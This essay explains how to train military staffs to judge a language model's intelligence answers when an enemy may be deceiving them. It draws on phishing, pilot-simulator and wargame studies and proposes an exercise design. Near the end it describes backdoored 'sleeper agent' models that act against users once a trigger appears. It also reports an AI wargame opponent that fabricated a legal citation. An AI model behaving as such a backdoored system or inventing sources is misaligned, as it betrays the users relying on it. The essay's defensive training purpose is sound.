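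The two kinds of result differ less than they seem to. Ibrahim and colleagues express each effect as a fraction of the spread in people's answers, a scale on which 0.2 is usually considered small. The stronger warnings lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11, which was statistically significant, and lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09, which was not. The true effect on that belief could be anything from a slight increase to a reduction of about 0.2. It is safer to conclude that the warnings had little effect on either people's opinions of the chatbot or its influence on them than that they changed only the opinions.

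Even so, this was an easy test for a warning, because the banner described exactly the behaviour people then saw and stayed on the screen while they saw it. An officer in a war would have to remember a warning from a course and recognise the behaviour in a different form. On the other hand, an officer checking an estimate about a tank brigade may find it easier to accept correction than someone with a stake in believing they were right in a quarrel, at least before the officer reports the estimate to the commander.

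Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak effect. People may think a general warning doesn't apply to them, since they accept that others are biased but doubt that they are biased themselves. The warnings also didn't change how understood and validated the chatbot made people feel. If the chatbot influences people through those feelings, a one-sentence warning about the software won't remove that influence.

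### Employees and fake emails

None of these experiments included an opponent who chose what the learner saw. The largest trials of training people to spot deception come from computer security, where companies send their own staff fake phishing emails that imitate a trusted sender to get the reader to click a link or give up a password. Employees who click usually see a short lesson on the signs they missed.

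Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The content of the email mattered much more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy.

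These trials do test people on untaught material, in that later emails used different stories from earlier ones. The gap between the two baits matters for exercises too because, as with the crude first drafts in MISBELIEF, seeing through a clumsy deception is poor evidence that someone would resist a better one.

The comparison is unfair to teaching because most of the hospital employees spent a minute or less on the training page, whereas an instructor can make officers sit through a course and discuss it. In other ways, officers have the harder job. An employee sees the deceiver's own message, with its odd address or strange wording, but an officer may see only a model's summary of reports about decoys that leaves out the signs of fakery. Deleting a suspicious email usually does little harm, while ignoring a true report that the brigade has moved could mean losing a bridge. The organisations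 also wrote the fake emails themselves, so the trials tested people against a variety of tricks but not against an enemy who adapts to what worked before.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) reports an earlier 15-month trial, with more than 14,000 employees of a large company, that had a result that may transfer better. The lessons shown after a click did not make employees more resistant, and may even have made them more likely to click again. But when employees had a button for reporting suspicious emails, enough of them used it quickly and accurately for the company to detect new campaigns early. The company needed only a few employees to notice the deception and a simple way for them to report it. A headquarters could give the same means of reporting to officers who doubt an answer but can't yet say what is wrong with it.

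## How can exercises prepare people for surprise and deception?

Officers can learn in a course how a language model fails, but in an exercise they have to decide whether to act on its answers while other work piles up. The best evidence on whether such practice prepares people for surprise comes from airline pilots, who use simulators to rehearse emergencies that most of them will never face in flight. This evidence is much less useful for understanding deception, because no enemy chooses what a pilot's instruments show.

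### Predictable and varied drills for pilots

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how 18 active Boeing 747 pilots handled a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off in a realistic simulator. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those they had practised. They often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* adds that the surprised pilots took longer to respond.

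Geven's explanation was that ordinary drills don't teach people to recognise a problem. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail practises responding to the failure, but not noticing it. Similarly, a staff that knows the deception phase starts on Wednesday doesn't practise noticing that deception has begun. A review of 173 mechanical failures aboard US Air Force fighters is consistent with this. Pilots who had practised more made better decisions if they had rehearsed the whole emergency, but practice made no measurable difference if part of the situation was new.

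Researchers in the Netherlands tested unpredictable practice as a remedy in 2018. Twenty airline pilots flew 14 short practice runs, about half an hour in all, in a simulated light aircraft that most of them barely knew. Half of them knew which part would fail and flew nearly identical runs several times. The other half knew only that something would go wrong. For them, the failures came in mixed order, at different moments and on different sides, with changing wind, and they learned what had happened only after the first run of each pair.

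Both groups then faced two surprises. In the first, which was unrelated to the practice, an instrument showed a speed that fell further and further below the true speed. In the second, an engine slowly lost power and then the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised these two failures separately, but not together and not through to a landing.

| Result | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
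|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway after the engine and rudder failures | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight after those failures | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average time to identify the false speed reading | 118 seconds | 136 seconds |

The difference in landings is large, even for such small groups, but the difference in the last row could easily be chance. Varied practice helped pilots apply practised principles to a new combination of failures. It did not clearly make them better at handling surprises in general, although a test of 20 people could have missed a modest benefit. If the same is true of staffs, officers who have practised with decoys and with silent radios might cope when both occur at once, but might do no better than anyone else against a completely different trick.

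The pilots with varied practice were also slower to identify some of the failures during training. An airline that judged the two programmes by how smoothly the sessions went would have chosen the worse one, and a headquarters that values smooth exercises could make the same mistake.

More variety in training isn't always better. In *Negative transfer of training of suboptimal degrees of variability*, Landman, Pennings and colleagues (2022) taught 76 volunteers a computer game in which they flew a spaceship and disarmed three types of mine, each with its own key sequence. One group practised a single sequence per session, a second practised all three in mixed order from the start, and a third began with separate sequences and mixed them later. When the mines came in mixed order, the first group was the slowest. When a new type of mine required parts of two known sequences, the second group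 made the most errors. These differences had disappeared a week later.

This seems to contradict the earlier experiment, in which variety helped people handle a new combination. The results probably differ because the airline pilots already knew how to fly, while the volunteers were learning everything at once. Officers who have never used a language model probably need some ordinary practice with it before an exercise tries to deceive them. The vanishing effects are also a concern, because months may pass between an exercise and a war.

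It also matters whether an exercise surprises people or only startles them. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* distinguishes the two. The researchers used rare or hard-to-explain events to cause surprise, and sudden, loud or threatening events to cause startle. Waking a staff with sirens at three in the morning will startle them, but it won't give them practice in explaining unexpected events, such as a familiar wood going quiet.

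### What armed forces do and propose

Chinese military writers have proposed such training for officers who use AI. Defense One reports that PLA Daily recommended adding deception scenarios to simulations and holding war games in which operators practise spotting and overriding bad advice. Later commentary called for games in which instructors can see when and why officers overrule a wrong algorithm.

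These articles show what Chinese officers think their army should do, but they aren't evidence of what it routinely does. The evidence of practice with decoys is firmer. It includes the trap at Zhurihe and an air force drone regiment that added "real and fake targets" to its drills in August 2023, so that pilots had to tell them apart. But sorting decoys on a screen trains pilots to judge images, and an officer who reads a model's summary may never see the image.

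The proposal also has a gap, at least as Defense One reports it, because an instructor who records only when officers overrule a wrong algorithm won't notice officers who overrule a correct one.

Defense One recommends that the United States give opposing forces AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception kits, and put real and fake targets into every major exercise. Deception need not be expensive, since Maurin says that small units can improvise it from equipment they already have. In a headquarters exercise, though, inflatable tanks achieve nothing if scriptwriters supply all the reports. The opposing force would also need permission to write false reports, or to stage events that honest observers then misreport. The control group would have to let a successful deception continue even if it took the exercise off its planned course.

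Using AI to play an enemy that varies its behaviour might be cheaper than using a team of experts. But this was hard to do with an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT in an Arctic game that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025 and reported on in June 2026. Fifteen defence attachés and other senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries played against ChatGPT as Russia, which had anchored a drilling platform inside Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The model's instructions were to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of Russian institutions and the risks of escalation before each move.

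Participants thought the pressure rose in measured steps almost regardless of what NATO did. The instructions allowed events to change the model's priorities, but the shifts were so small that they hardly altered its behaviour. For example, an attack by NATO added 0.1 to the weight of the Russian defence ministry. The Institute recommends much larger shifts, such as a jump in Russia's appetite for risk after a humiliation or a sharp retreat after a firm commitment of NATO forces, but it has not reported testing them. The game was designed to evaluate the model, not to train the attachés, so it doesn't show whether they learned to handle surprise. The instructions also rewarded caution, and a stronger model with better instructions might be far less predictable.

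When a language model plays the enemy in training, instructors need to know whether a falsehood was part of the enemy's plan or a mistake by the model, because otherwise they can't explain afterwards what the players should have noticed. In one episode, the AI playing Russia declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" and cited a 1974 convention on safety at sea, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such a zone. The Institute lists the wrong citation among the model's factual errors, but it also praises the AI for fabricating a legal framework that forced the allies into a realistic debate, apparently referring to the same claim.

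### What users are taught now

The number of people to train is very large. In September, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the Pentagon's platform for generative AI had passed two million users in a single week. On 7 December, Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* that the department was still working on baseline training, and that a senior training official called some of the requirements "very basic". Such training would presumably cover what the tools are and how to use them safely, which is much easier than recognising an enemy's deception in a model's fluent summary.

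In March 2026, Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep its AI users sharp, or even monitoring how AI affected them. A former senior military official who had worked on AI in combat settings suggested that, given the urgency of deployment, "maybe that hasn't been put in place". The official also guessed that the AI companies had at most one or two people on site to help everyday users.

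This is weak evidence that no such training exists, because it comes from one journalist's inquiries and a former official who was partly guessing. Units may also train in ways they don't publicise. Officers at the Command and General Staff College, for example, had already practised correcting a model's rulings in a wargame. But this evidence and the December report together make it unlikely that most American users have had systematic practice in judging a model's answers under deception.

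Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on transformation, told Defense One that users must be able to critique what AI shows them and make sure they are not fooled by a "false presentation of things". He described this as something that still needed attention, so NATO may not yet have a settled programme.

A RAND report described by Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, suggests short certificates that personnel could collect to build up their AI skills, along with changes to existing military education. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers weapons but not software that analyses intelligence or ranks courses of action. They want operators, commanders and technical staff to learn how such software fails, including through false sensor data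 that an enemy supplies. That knowledge would be useful, but officers would also need practice, because people in the classroom studies often learned about a model's limits without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### An exercise built around the model's answers

An exercise could give officers that practice by having them ask the model a hundred questions over two weeks. The design below combines findings from several fields, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

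For every question, the control team first writes down where the tank brigade really is and what it is doing. It then prepares the reports that the staff will receive and marks each one as honest, mistaken, stale or planted. The staff doesn't see these marks.

The team then gives the reports several times to the same model the staff will use and notes which answers are right. It uses the model's real mistakes because invented ones, though easier to produce, might carry signs that real ones lack. If the model is strong, the opposing force may have to rewrite its deceptions before any succeed, as happened in the MISBELIEF tests. The team has to repeat this work whenever the model changes.

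Next it chooses a mixture of cases in which strangeness alone doesn't give the answer away. One possible mixture is:

| How the situation looks | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 48 cases, such as a brigade sitting in its usual wood | 12 cases, such as a brigade that has left decoys and working radios behind |
| Strange | 32 cases, such as a brigade leaving by rail, which the model infers from the freight wagons | 8 cases, such as a river crossing for which the model assumes the enemy's old bridging vehicle |

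In this mixture, the model is wrong in 20% of the situations that look normal and 20% of those that look strange. The strange cases the model gets right matter most, because an exercise without them would teach officers to reject anything unusual. In a real war, strangeness may well be a useful warning, so instructors should explain afterwards that they chose these proportions for teaching and that officers shouldn't expect to see them again.

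For each question, officers record their own estimate and the reports behind it before they see the model's answer. They can then act on the answer, reject it or request one of a limited number of daily checks, such as a drone flight or a call to a railway worker. They also write one sentence explaining their choice. Recording the estimate first lets instructors see when the model improved or worsened an officer's judgement, but it won't stop a confident wrong answer from swaying the officer, as Fregosi and colleagues found.

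In the first week, the control team reveals the truth every evening, because people learn a cue much faster with prompt results. In the second week, it withholds the truth for days while the staff builds further decisions on its earlier ones. An experiment with pilots gives some support for letting mistakes develop. Landman (2023) compared pilots who responded at once to the start of a stall with pilots who had to wait and feel it develop, and concluded that experiencing the progression helped later performance, even though waiting went against procedure. The pilots who waited also did better at recognising the signs of a stall, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

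Delay can lead officers to blame the wrong decision or the wrong adviser, as players in Parakh and Feigh's naval game often did. In the final review, instructors can use the written record to trace the chain in each case and show officers which report misled them and which sign they could have noticed.

Scoring must count both kinds of error. The table compares four ways of treating the model's answers to the hundred cases. The last row is an invented result for an officer who examines the sources well.

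| How the officer treats the answers | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | Cases handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of them | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects those in strange situations | 12 | 32 | 56 |
| Rejects all of them | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Examines the sources | 5 | 8 | 87 |

If instructors counted only over-reliance, the officer who rejects every answer would come first, and the one who rejects every strange answer would rank above the one who accepts them all. The last column corrects this, but it gives every mistake the same weight. Losing track of a brigade does more harm than an unnecessary drone flight, so a commander should agree on the weights with the instructors before the exercise begins.

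The control team should also keep one kind of deception out of the practice and use it only on the last day. Otherwise a good score might mean only that the officers have learned the instructors' habits.

### The price of suspicion

How suspicious a well-trained officer should be depends on how common deception is. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a trainee flags 80% of the model's answers that rest on deception and 20% of the rest. In a quiet period, 5% of the answers rest on deception. Out of 1,000 answers, the trainee flags 40 of the 50 deceptive ones and 190 of the other 950, so only 40 of the 230 flags (17%) are right. In a period of heavy deception, 40% of the answers rest on deception. The trainee then flags 320 of the 400 deceptive answers and 120 of the other 600, so 320 of the 440 flags (73%) are right.

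| Answers that rest on deception | Flags per 1,000 answers | Flags that are right | Deceptions missed | Flags for each deception caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 230 | 17% | 10 | 5.8 |
| 40% | 440 | 73% | 80 | 1.4 |

The trainee is equally skilled in both rows. In the quiet period, colleagues would see five false alarms for every real one and might reasonably complain, while in the second period the same habit would look like excellent judgement. An instructor therefore needs to know how active the enemy was before judging a trainee's skill by the share of flags that were right.

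The best level of suspicion changes too. Compare this trainee with a more trusting one who flags 50% of the deceptive answers and 5% of the rest. Suppose the staff loses one hour to each false alarm and five hours to each missed deception.

- At 5% deception, the suspicious trainee costs 240 hours (190 false alarms and 10 misses) and the trusting one about 173 (47.5 false alarms and 25 misses).
- At 40% deception, the suspicious trainee costs 520 hours and the trusting one 1,030.

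Officers lose the same amount of time with either habit when about 9% of answers rest on deception. If they lose fifty hours to a missed deception instead of five, the break-even point falls to about 1%. Officers should therefore be quicker to doubt an answer about a tank brigade than one about tomorrow's fuel deliveries, even when an enemy is equally likely to have interfered with either.

Deception can be common in some parts of a war. Maurin cites media reports that unarmed decoys made up half of the drones in Russian swarms sent against Ukraine. That is a share of drones, not of a model's answers, and other kinds of evidence in the same war may have been almost free of deception.

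A staff can estimate the current level of deception from its own checks. If the trainee's flagging rates from exercises still hold, and half of the flags now prove right, about 20% of answers rest on deception. But those rates may not hold in war, and a good enemy may fool the check as well as the model. The staff would then record a real deception as a false alarm, conclude that deception had declined, and relax while it continued.

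An exercise should therefore change the level of deception between phases without announcing it, and instructors should score how quickly officers both lower and raise their trust in response. If the level stayed the same, officers would learn a fixed amount of doubt, as participants may have done in He and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews.

### Can the enemy learn from the exercise too?

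Rehearsed deception also becomes familiar. Officers who have seen inflatable tanks in three exercises will look for inflatable tanks when the enemy is using a different deception. The pilot experiments on balance support this objection, since varied practice gave no clear advantage with the false speed reading.

Instead of learning each trick separately, officers can practise asking which sources the enemy knew about, which of those a single plan could have fooled, and what they would expect to see elsewhere if the report were true. These questions apply equally to decoys, forged messages and a trusted channel that suddenly carries false reports. It is uncertain whether officers who practise them on one trick will ask them about another, but the unannounced deception on the last day would give instructors some indication. Letting the opposing force choose its own tricks, and rewarding it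 when they work, should also keep officers from preparing only for the tricks their instructors favour.

Exercises can also reveal a staff's methods. If an enemy learns that a staff distrusts reports that agree too neatly, it can add small disagreements to its false reports. It could even make true reports look staged so that the staff rejects them. A headquarters exercise on a closed network reveals less than decoys on a training ground that satellites pass over. A staff could also share its scoring method with allies while keeping its cases secret. But a leak becomes more likely as more people take part, and training only a few trusted officers won't help most of the people who use the model. Wide training in basic habits, such as opening the cited reports, seems worth the risk because an enemy will probably guess those habits anyway. A rule that depends on a sensor the enemy doesn't know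 about is better kept within the section that uses it.

Some attacks won't appear in an exercise. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of "sleeper agents", models tampered with so that they behave normally in testing and act against their users only when a particular trigger appears. Officers can't learn to recognise such a model by practising with it, because its answers are as good as they look until the trigger appears. But they can practise taking it out of use. If the staff runs part of each exercise without the model, officers will know how much slower their work becomes and which estimates they can still make. A commander who loses confidence in the model during a war will then have a staff that has practised working without it.
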